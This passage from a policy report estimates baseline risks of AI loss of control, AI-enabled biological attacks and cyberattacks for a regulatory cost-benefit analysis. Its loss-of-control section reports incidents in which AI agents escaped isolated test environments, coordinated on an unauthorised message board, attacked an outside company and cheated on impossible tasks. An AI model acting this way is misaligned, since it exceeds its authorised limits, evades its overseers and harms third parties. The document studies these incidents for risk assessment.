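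Estimating the annual risk after that date is much harder. The capability would exist for about 95% of the decade from 2027 to 2036 with the earlier date and 89% with the later one. If the annual hazard after arrival could be anything from 0.01% to 1%, the estimate could vary by a factor of 100. More precise horizons would therefore barely narrow the baseline, at least for a threshold this close.

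### Why a benchmark score does not convert to deaths or dollars

An analyst can measure how losses depend on a benchmark score only if losses have varied with the score. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, METR's time horizon has risen from a few minutes to about a week, while deaths from AI catastrophes have stayed at zero. A curve fitted to those points would be flat even if the risk were about to rise steeply.

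The tasks are also a poor match for the event. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. One of the measure's developers reports, in a note on its limitations published by METR (2026), that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Even ordinary economic value is hard to infer from the scores. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate.

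It is also unclear which success rate matters. If an agent had to complete 20 steps in a row without a mistake, a 50% success rate on each step would give it about a one-in-a-million chance of finishing, while a 99% rate would give it an 82% chance. An agent that could retry each step unnoticed might need far less reliability. METR's developer thinks measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, more than the entire suite contained in January.

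Evidence from outside the benchmark is mixed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real tasks OpenAI's models complete inside the company grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's review of Anthropic's internal data found that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

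Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so an agency citing the review would be asking the public to trust METR's judgment. All three sources also concern only how fast AI is improving, so they don't help estimate how much damage a given improvement would cause.

### How precursor analysis works

To learn from accidents that almost happened, analysts at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) take a failure that occurred at a plant, enter it in the plant's event tree, and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too.

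Suppose a plant loses outside power and one of its two backup generators doesn't start. If the second generator fails 2% of the time, and crews fail to restore power before the core overheats in 10% of such cases, the event had a 0.2% chance of becoming a meltdown. Analysts can then add up these conditional probabilities:

estimated accidents per year = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / years observed

Fifty such events in ten years would give an estimate of 1% a year for the whole industry, even if no core had melted.

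*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines a near miss as an unplanned event that causes no loss but could have done so under different conditions. Several of the 2026 AI incidents caused some harm, but relative to a $100 billion catastrophe, they were all near misses at most. The question is how close they came to causing a catastrophe of that size.

### What happened in 2026

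*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audits 22 incidents from January 2025 to September 2026 in which an AI agent did or attempted something its operator had not approved. Twelve occurred in evaluations, six in internal tests, and three in training or evaluation environments from which agents reached public services. Only one, the deletion of a company's database, occurred in ordinary deployment. Twenty of the 22 had effects outside the approved limits. The paper is a single-author preprint, so its counts are more useful here than its theory.

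The largest incident, which became public in July 2026, was the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes how OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment, communicated through an improvised, unauthorised message board and attacked the company over several days. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Because the 1,200 were already using an unauthorised channel, the resulting 58% is not an estimate of how often agents in general break into companies.

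OpenAI attributed the incident partly to impossible tasks. The evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Bouke calculates from these figures that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had affected outside systems during evaluations. One of them stopped its attack when it identified the computer it had compromised as unrelated to its assignment. But a developer that publishes only the incidents it finds leaves out how often agents tried something similar and failed. Bouke found that the incident reports omit both the number of earlier unauthorised attempts and the number that the test environment blocked.

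The UK AI Security Institute did report the total number of runs in its cyber testing, so a rate can be calculated. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. Accounting only for sampling error, the underlying rate could be roughly 4% to 15%. The test conditions were unusual because the agents had access to the open internet, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable to the agent.

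Those conditions can change the rate greatly. In one study in Bouke's audit, the rate of unauthorised effects ranged from 0% to 55%, depending on whether the researchers had weakened the agent's constraints and given it an opportunity to cross them. In another, letting GPT-5 refer a task to a human cut its rate of cheating on impossible tasks from 54% to 9%. A third found no unauthorised tool use in 840 runs, but the test software blocked the prohibited tools, so the result is weak evidence of what the agents would otherwise have done.

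An agency therefore can't multiply 8.2% by the number of times people use AI agents. At that rate, a million ordinary runs would produce 82,000 unsanctioned actions, but Bouke's audit contains one deployment incident in 21 months. Many real cases surely go unreported, and some take months to surface. For example, OpenAI detected an intrusion into an Australian government statistics portal almost eight weeks after it happened, and disclosed it six weeks after that. Still, underreporting alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

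### From an incident to a catastrophe

The 20 incidents with outside effects amount to about 11.5 a year. To convert that frequency into a hazard with the precursor formula, the agency needs to supply the average chance that such an incident becomes a catastrophe.

| Average chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe | Implied hazard per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0012% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.012% |
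| 1 in 10,000 | 0.12% |
| 1 in 4,600 | 0.25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2% |

The NRC can calculate the equivalent chance for a reactor because it knows how often generators and valves fail. For an AI incident to cause $100 billion in US losses, the agents would have to keep operating after people noticed them, reach systems whose failure could cause losses that large, and do damage that nobody could quickly repair. No one has measured the probability of any of these steps. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) includes among its open research questions which kinds of deviation are warning shots and how far anyone can extrapolate from them.

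There is a little evidence on whether governments could stop such an incident. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated 13 government capabilities, such as containing a deployed model, against a set of AI crises. In some loss-of-control scenarios, they rated as many as 12 of the 13 as indispensable, so one gap could defeat the whole response. The research team made these ratings itself, with at most two per capability, and presents them as illustrations.

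They also argue that governments should build capabilities that would help in many possible crises instead of ranking such risks by likelihood, because experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. This is sensible advice for an emergency planner, but an agency writing an RIA has to show that one rule is worth its cost, and it can't work out from a list of useful capabilities how often anyone would need them.

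The average in the table also doesn't show how much one incident could matter. If 19 of the incidents each had a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a catastrophe and the Hugging Face break-in had a 1-in-2,000 chance, the hazard would be about 0.03% a year, almost all of it from the break-in. An agency would learn more from studying that incident carefully than from a longer list of minor ones.

The incidents are also not independent draws from a stable process. Nineteen of the 22 involved open internet access from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Better isolation could therefore reduce the number of incidents quickly, and developers tightened their controls after the summer. But more capable agents could make each remaining incident more dangerous. A rate calculated from 2025 and 2026 could therefore be too high or too low for 2030.

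### Written scenarios and underwriters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate harms that have no precedent. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who acts, in what order, and where someone could intervene. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely the story is and how large the losses would be. The agency publishes the story with the estimates, adds the estimates to its running total, and repeats the process with a new story.

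The proposal is modeled on a federal exercise under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, in which insurers estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks, such as a radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta. The exercise mainly collects loss estimates, so it is a precedent for only half of the proposal. The other half, estimating the probabilities that a no-rule baseline lacks, would be new.

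Carpenter and colleagues argue that an analyst who relies on past events will underestimate the risk. In their model, the expected annual loss that such an analyst misses is

missed loss = (1 − π) × λ × ξ

where λ is the annual rate of the imagined catastrophes, ξ is their average loss, and π is the share of them that the analyst would have noticed anyway. With a rate of 0.1% a year, an average loss of $1 trillion and π at 30%, the analyst misses $700 million a year.

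This formula assumes that the underwriters' estimates are right on average. It measures how far the other analyst falls short of those estimates, so it can't show that the estimates are accurate. Underwriters usually price risks from past claims, but there are none for an AI catastrophe. If they all overestimated λ by a factor of ten, the analyst's apparent error would grow by the same factor.

Adding detail to a story makes that exact story less likely, but often makes it feel more plausible. Carpenter and colleagues would keep the writers separate from the underwriters, which at least prevents people from assigning probabilities to stories they wrote themselves. The agency would still have to combine the stories without double-counting overlapping ones, and decide when it had enough stories.

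They acknowledge that real catastrophes may come in clusters, which their model ignores, and that a misaligned AI system might favour actions that people had not imagined. They therefore suggest keeping some of the scenarios private. This would be awkward for an agency, because the public is entitled to comment on the basis for a rule.

The proposal is still theoretical and gives no probability for any AI scenario, but it could help with the step that precursor analysis lacks. An agency could start each scenario from a real incident, such as the Hugging Face break-in, and write out what would have had to go wrong next. AI and security specialists could estimate the probability of each step, and underwriters could estimate the resulting losses.

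### A baseline for loss of control

All the incidents above count towards loss of control, even those that took the form of cyberattacks, because nobody used the agents with the intention of causing serious harm. They show that agents sometimes act against outside organisations without permission, which makes a baseline of exactly zero hard to defend, but they don't establish a rate for catastrophes.

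Capability trends and recorded incidents are mainly useful as evidence for forecasters. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance that the hazard from frontier AI is 1% a year and a 90% chance that it is only 0.01%. The expert's average is 0.109%. Four years without a catastrophe should lower it to 0.106%. If an incident as serious as the Hugging Face break-in was twice as likely in the 1% case, learning of it should raise the original 0.109% to 0.19%. The incident would have to be almost three times as likely in that case to raise the average to the break-even hazard of 0.25%.

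Experts will disagree about that ratio because some will see agents that deliberately exceeded their instructions, while others will see badly isolated tests with impossible tasks. If the small shifts participants expected in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial study are any guide, the break-in changed few minds among people who already had settled views.

For now, an agency could present loss of control as three scenarios, with a 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% chance each year of an event that costs the United States more than $100 billion. At the recent frequency of incidents, the average chance that an incident becomes such a catastrophe would be about 1 in 115,000, 1 in 11,500 or 1 in 1,150, respectively. The annual rates derived earlier from the 2022 tournament for 2030 to 2050 (0.036% and 0.24%) fall within this range, though they are for a much larger event that could also result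 from misuse. A sceptic could reasonably argue for a chance below 0.01%, which would also be consistent with the incident record.

If the average loss were $1 trillion, the $500-million rule would pass only in the 1% scenario. The agency should not average the three scenarios as if they were equally likely, since it chose them to span the disagreement. It could instead ask a panel of experts whether the average incident had more than a 1 in 4,600 chance of becoming a catastrophe. The experts should first see the number of test runs, the conditions of each test and the cases in which an agent stopped by itself.

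## How likely is an AI-enabled biological catastrophe without a rule?

There is more direct evidence about biological misuse than about loss of control. Researchers have asked experts specifically about human-caused epidemics, and they have watched novices attempt laboratory work with and without AI. Biological attacks and laboratory accidents also have a history that predates frontier AI, so an agency can build this baseline in two steps:

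hazard without a rule = hazard without frontier AI + hazard that AI adds

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* also recommends first estimating the risk from attackers who use little or no AI, then estimating uplift, which is how much AI increases the number of attacks or their chance of success. As in the earlier cyber example, a rule that only makes frontier models safer can reduce only uplift.

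### The risk without AI

As far as anyone knows, no terrorist has ever started an epidemic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by Luca Righetti of the nonprofit GovAI, reviews the record. The deliberate cases include two that fell far short of 100,000 deaths: the Rhodesian government's chemical and biological weapons programme, which killed hundreds of people in the 1970s, and the anthrax letters of 2001.

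Accidents are harder to count. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* summarises a history of laboratory leaks in the medical journal BMJ that describes them as "not uncommon". Most leaks infect few people, but the 1977 influenza pandemic, which Righetti lists as a possible accidental release, may be the important exception. It is usually thought to have killed several hundred thousand people.

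The base rate depends heavily on whether the agency counts the 1977 pandemic as human-caused. If it doesn't, the count of human-caused epidemics this size is zero for the roughly 80 years since 1945, and the 95% upper limit on the rate is just under 4% a year. If it does, the estimate is 1.25% a year, with a 95% interval from about 0.03% to 7%. Also counting COVID-19, whose origin is disputed, would double the estimate to 2.5%. The record rules out very high rates but is too sparse to distinguish 0.1% a year from 1%.

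Forecasters disagree almost as widely. In a survey published in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The question covered accidents as well as attacks. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, a gap of at least 200-fold. The mean must be at least 0.33%, because the top half of the panel contributes nearly that much, and a few very high answers could have pushed it well above that.

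These forecasts for 2028 include the effect of whatever AI the participants expected to exist by then. Righetti instead estimates the risk with no AI uplift. He puts the annual chance that an individual or a group of up to five people causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths at 0.15%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. The six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed his report gave a median of 0.1%. His death threshold is lower than FRI's, which raises the estimate, but he leaves out accidents, governments and larger groups, which lowers it.

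Forecasters agree more about risks that have a longer historical record. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that two groups in FRI's 2022 tournament gave very similar medians for a catastrophe from a natural pathogen, 1% among superforecasters and 0.85% among biorisk experts. The experts were generally more worried than the superforecasters about other biological catastrophes. The most likely explanation for the agreement on natural pathogens is that natural pandemics have happened often enough to anchor both groups' estimates.

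An agency could reasonably use 0.1% to 0.3% a year as a central range for the risk without AI. It should say that the upper end comes from forecasts that already include some effect of AI, and that individual experts' estimates fall far above and below the range.

### What forecasters thought AI would add

The main evidence for the second step is FRI's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Its panel had 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research. Participants estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then revised their estimates under 13 assumptions about what language models could do by early 2026 and under further assumptions about safeguards.

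One assumption participants considered was that a model had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about why laboratory experiments go wrong.

| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best virology team on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

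The Forecasting Research Institute reports similar results for the superforecasters. The 0.4% is a reduction from 1.25%, not 1.5%, so an agency should not present it as the risk that would remain after a model passed the virology test.

The reduction also depends on both restrictions on AI models and screening of DNA orders. In the more detailed version of the scenario, governments require frontier models to be proprietary, developers protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), and major economies require synthetic DNA sellers to screen customers and orders. A rule on AI developers would provide only the restrictions on models. Some of the DNA screening may already belong in the baseline, since Homeland Security News Wire lists a November 2026 report in Science that the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Developers' existing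 safeguards also belong in the baseline.

It is tempting to subtract 0.3% from 1.5% and call the remaining 1.2 percentage points AI's contribution. But the 0.3% is an average over futures in which a model passes the test and futures in which none does. If an expert gave a 10% chance to a model passing by early 2026, their risk without that capability would have to be about 0.17%:

(10% × 1.5%) + (90% × 0.17%) ≈ 0.3%

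At a 20% chance, the risk without the capability would fall to zero. The medians are therefore consistent only if the typical expert thought an early pass was unlikely, though medians need not be exactly consistent with each other.

A second difficulty is that an expert told that models had passed the test by early 2026 would probably also expect models in 2028 to be better overall, with more ways to help an attacker. The 1.5% includes that expectation, so it doesn't isolate how much the ability tested would change the risk.

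### The condition was met, but the forecasts did not rise

Most participants did not expect a model to match the best team until after 2030. FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, before FRI published the study. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, models had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

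If the experts' conditional forecast still held, the no-rule baseline for 2028 would now be about 1.5%. FRI's later survey suggests that forecasters don't believe the risk is that high. The median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though FRI began work on the survey after August 2025, when o3's result was already public. The later question also counted $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the forecast slightly.

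Several explanations are possible. The panel was different, and some members may not have known about the test result. Others may have assumed that developers' safeguards would hold. People also often find a capability less alarming once it exists and nothing terrible has happened, and some participants may have decided that the test was a poor guide to what an attacker could do. The explanation matters for the baseline. If forecasters were relying on safeguards, the risk would return if developers dropped them, which would not be the case if forecasters had lost confidence in the test.

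FRI could find out by giving the 2025 panel its own earlier answers and asking which it would change. Until then, an agency should treat 1.5% as a high scenario rather than as the current expert view.

### What happened when novices tried the laboratory work

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether models with high test scores help people in a laboratory. The study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Half, chosen at random, could use frontier models and the internet, while the other half had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the construction of a virus, using a harmless stand-in. The developers' safety classifiers, which would normally block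 some biological requests, were off.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

That result is much weaker evidence of no effect than it sounds. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Their 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

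They also found signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After the trial, the researchers fitted a statistical model that combined the tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. An agency should not multiply 1.4 by itself for each task an attacker would have to complete, because the same model gave a 1.32-fold increase for the three core tasks together, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

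AI helped far more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology questions and computer tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The study had only 57 participants, and one group of ten alternated between working with AI and without it.

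Both studies used models from about the same period, so better models don't explain the gap. Novices can copy a correct answer into a form more easily than they can carry out a physical procedure. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, presumably because videos show what the work looks like.

Bad advice was an obstacle as well as a lack of hands-on skill. SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire. The next generation of models could help novices a great deal if they failed because the advice was wrong, but might help them only slightly if they failed because they lacked practice.

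### Why the trial and the forecasts differ

The trial tested whether a novice who has a laboratory, materials and eight weeks can complete certain tasks. FRI's participants were forecasting the risk of a catastrophe, which also depends on how many people would try, whether anyone would stop them, and whether the disease would spread. A forecast of 1.5% and a trial with no significant effect can therefore both be reasonable.

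In Righetti's model, much depends on the other links. He supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a known virus and also helps attackers plan. The annual risk of an epidemic then rises about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. With his central values, the graduates' greater laboratory success alone would about triple the risk. The rest of the increase comes from assuming that AI also helps trained biologists and people without science degrees, and that people are more willing to try if they expect to succeed. A trial that recruits law-abiding novices can't test any of those assumptions.

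In his no-AI scenario, most of the risk comes from people with doctorates in laboratory biology, who are few but far more likely to succeed. They would also be better than novices at spotting wrong advice. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support weapons development. That description could also fit legitimate research, but it is a reminder that novices are not the only potential attackers. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

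The trial still bears on the forecasts, because many experts mispredicted its results. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey conducted before the results were known, the 77 participants' median forecast was a success rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, even though they know the work best. Forecasters in the 2025 study had underestimated how quickly models would pass a written test, whereas those in the later survey overestimated how much models would help in the laboratory. Together these errors suggest that experts had exaggerated how directly test scores translate into laboratory success.

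After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast for 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% overall, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately. These changes are small given that the trial contradicted most forecasts, which suggests that participants had not based their estimates mainly on novices' laboratory skills.

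FRI also asked participants to estimate the risk if more people with AI succeeded in a future trial. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. A fivefold increase in success, from 5% to 25%, roughly doubled the estimated risk. If the same relationship held for small effects, the 1.32-fold increase for the core tasks would raise the risk by about 16%, adding only 0.03 percentage points to a hazard of 0.2%. A 2.35-fold increase, the upper end of the interval for the core-task estimate, would add about 0.1 points.

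An agency should not pool all this evidence as if it came from independent groups. Righetti co-authored the FRI study and was a senior author of the laboratory trial, and FRI helped run the survey for his report. The overlap doesn't make any of the work unreliable, but a mistaken assumption could easily appear in the study, the trial and the report.

### What developers have concluded about their own models

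The trial tested models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, CB-1 for help with existing weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections as Opus 5, again on the basis of CB-1.

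The CB-2 judgment is less settled. In June, Anthropic said that without safeguards, its Mythos 5 model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. The threshold also changed during the year. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the earlier version described help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new version, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording seems harder to meet. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the threshold for novel weapons among its updates.

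Outsiders can only partly check these findings. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that a later model, Mythos 5.1, had not reached CB-2. The reviewers found that Anthropic relied on labor-intensive tests, and that the newest automated CB-2 test they knew of dated from May.

None of these thresholds comes with a probability. A developer's decision to treat a model as CB-1 does not establish Righetti's 1% scenario, although both concern known weapons. His scenario requires a controlled trial in which AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus, and a developer can treat a model as CB-1 without any such trial. The findings are better used as a reason to doubt that the 2025 results still apply.

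OpenAI's tests point in the same direction. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory evaluation of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out on its own. If models could one day direct real laboratory equipment, a novice's lack of manual skill would matter much less, but a simulation falls far short of showing that they can.

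### Expected American deaths

Righetti's central estimate is that an epidemic that takes hold would kill 2.5 million people worldwide. Under the earlier assumptions (an even spread and $13 million per death), about 100,000 of the dead would be Americans and the loss would be $1.3 trillion. The table combines that loss with different estimates of the hazard AI adds. The last column uses the earlier example of a rule that costs $500 million a year.

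| Basis for AI's addition | Added hazard per year | Expected US deaths per year | Value per year | Share of AI's addition the rule must remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial, converted with forecasters' answers | 0.03 points | 30 | $0.4 billion | Impossible |
| Forecasters, if a future trial found fivefold uplift | 0.4 points | 400 | $5.2 billion | 10% |
| Righetti's reviewers | 0.5 points | 500 | $6.5 billion | 8% |
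| Righetti | 0.9 points | 900 | $11.7 billion | 4% |
| Experts in the 2025 study | 1.2 points | 1,200 | $15.6 billion | 3% |

Expected deaths vary by a factor of 40 across the table. The first row reflects mid-2025 models used by novices. The other rows describe capabilities that researchers have not demonstrated in a laboratory, except for the last, which describes a test result that later forecasters seem to have discounted. No row is a direct estimate for the models of late 2026.

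The assumed death toll matters as much as the hazard. If the epidemic killed 100,000 people worldwide instead, every figure for deaths and value would be 25 times smaller. Even the 2025 experts' 1.2 points would then be worth only about $620 million a year, barely more than the rule's cost. The figures also assume that deaths are spread evenly across the world's population. Americans made up about 6% of the roughly 20 million people who died because of COVID-19, and using that share would raise the figures by half.

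Righetti's simulation gives medians of 2,000 deaths a year worldwide without AI uplift and 14,000 with it, but a benefit calculation needs means. If the simulated deaths follow a lognormal distribution, his published ranges imply means about four times as high. AI would then add about 50,000 deaths a year worldwide instead of 12,000, including about 2,000 Americans instead of 480. These means depend heavily on the least certain part of the simulation, the small chance of an enormous epidemic.

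Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would narrow the range the most. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate, researchers would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group, three to four times as many as in 2025. Participants in FRI's second survey expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. If 25% succeeded, compared with 5% of those without AI, the survey answers imply a risk of 0.7% a year.

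## How likely is an AI-enabled cyber catastrophe without a rule?

Cyberattacks have left a much fuller loss record than human-caused epidemics. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that cybercrime does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage a year. That total comes from an enormous number of separate attacks. An agency therefore has plenty of data on smaller attacks, but nobody has documented a single attack that cost $100 billion, and the event defined earlier requires more than that in US losses from one origin.

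### What the largest incidents cost

NotPetya is probably the most expensive cyberattack so far. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence released destructive software through a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread to companies around the world. The usual damage estimate of $10 billion came from the White House, and Tom Bossert, then the president's homeland security adviser, later confirmed it to Wired. The White House was publicly blaming Russia, so it had little reason to choose a low figure. Six large victims, including Merck, FedEx and Maersk, together disclosed losses of about $2.3 billion. Much of the rest is an estimate of losses that companies never reported.

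A month earlier, WannaCry had locked hundreds of thousands of computers and disrupted British hospitals. Cyence, a firm that modelled cyber risk for insurers, estimated the cost at $4 billion, while others expected hundreds of millions. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, which insures businesses against outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft. The outage was an accident, but it showed how much disruption one widely used product can cause.

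Cyence and Parametrix sold products that seem more valuable when losses are large. The estimates also cover different groups of victims. Even if an agency accepted every estimate, the largest would be a tenth of the $100 billion threshold, and many of NotPetya's losses fell outside the United States.

### Insurers' scenarios

For larger events, insurers write scenarios. *Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and researchers at Cambridge, describes a hypothetical attack that damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and leaves 93 million people without power. It estimates the cost to the US economy at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the worst version. It places the scenario within the one-in-200-year range that insurers must be able to survive, which means an annual probability of at least 0.5%. That figure is a judgment, since no such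 attack has happened.

In a 2023 Lloyd's scenario, a cyberattack on a major payments system reduces global economic output by $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States. Because these figures are lost output, an agency could not simply add them to repair bills and other direct damage.

Alarming scenarios help Lloyd's sell cyber insurance, but an insurer that overstates its own exposure has to hold more capital. The age of the 2015 scenario is partly an advantage for a baseline, because the estimate predates frontier AI and so can't include its effects.

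### How SaferAI builds an estimate

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, starts from attackers' behaviour instead of the largest losses. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray and colleagues combine types of attacker, target and attack into scenarios. Their example lists produce 560 combinations, which they narrow to nine by removing implausible ones and favouring those with historical precedents. The nine range from amateur email fraud to espionage by a leading state.

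They then divide each scenario into four factors:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the attacker's chances of completing each stage of the attack, given that they completed the one before. The researchers take the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics.

Next, Murray and colleagues set every value for a world in which AI gives attackers no meaningful help. In one scenario, criminal groups of about ten people use ransomware against firms with 75 to 250 employees. The researchers assume there are 700 affiliates of ransomware services worldwide, estimate that 200 are groups of this size, and narrow these by target and method to about ten. They assume each group makes 200 attempts a year. Their ranges are 1 to 40 groups and 75 to 500 attempts per group,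 so the total could be as low as 75 attempts a year or as high as 20,000.

The most likely values for the chance of success at each stage range from 50% for getting malicious code to run to 90% for collecting the victim's data. Multiplying the values for the nine uncertain stages, up to the encryption of the victim's files, gives a 6.4% chance that an attack succeeds, or about 128 successful attacks a year. If AI eliminated only a quarter of the failures at every stage, that chance would rise to 14.3%, more than doubling the number of successful attacks.

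The SaferAI researchers tested the baseline review process by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is reassuring about large errors, but it is little evidence of whether a reviewer would notice that 60% should have been 40%.

### From a benchmark to a change in risk

Murray and colleagues next linked AI capability to the values in the model using two benchmarks. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and selected five from each benchmark. For each selected task, they asked experts to estimate a given factor's value if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to that difficulty.

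The experts followed the IDEA protocol described earlier, with superforecasters leading the discussion between the two rounds of estimates. Each expert gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. Asking for confidence separately is meant to reduce overconfidence.

This takes a lot of work. The ransomware scenario had ten factors and five capability levels, so each expert had to provide 50 sets of estimates. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The panel covered only this scenario.

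Finally, a computer simulation repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. The results show how uncertain the panel is about *average* annual damage rather than how much damage would vary from year to year. If 5% of the results exceeded $10 billion, the panel would be giving a 5% chance that average annual damage exceeds $10 billion. This differs from a 5% chance that damage exceeds that amount in a given year. An agency could easily confuse the two, especially since the method paper's abstract describes its outputs as probabilities of exceeding an annual amount.

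### What the nine models found

Seven of the nine scenarios had higher expected damage with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The increase was largest for email fraud by amateurs. None of the four factors consistently accounted for the increases. Expected damage was generally higher still with an AI system that could solve every benchmark task. The direction of these results is unsurprising, because Murray and colleagues selected only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a difference.

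The researchers also advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, partly because language models, not people, supplied the AI-related estimates for eight scenarios. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional profiles, such as a specialist in simulated attacks, and averaged the answers.

Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. When these estimates are multiplied together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large for the humans as for the simulated experts. The humans also gave much more weight to extreme outcomes, which matter most for a catastrophe.

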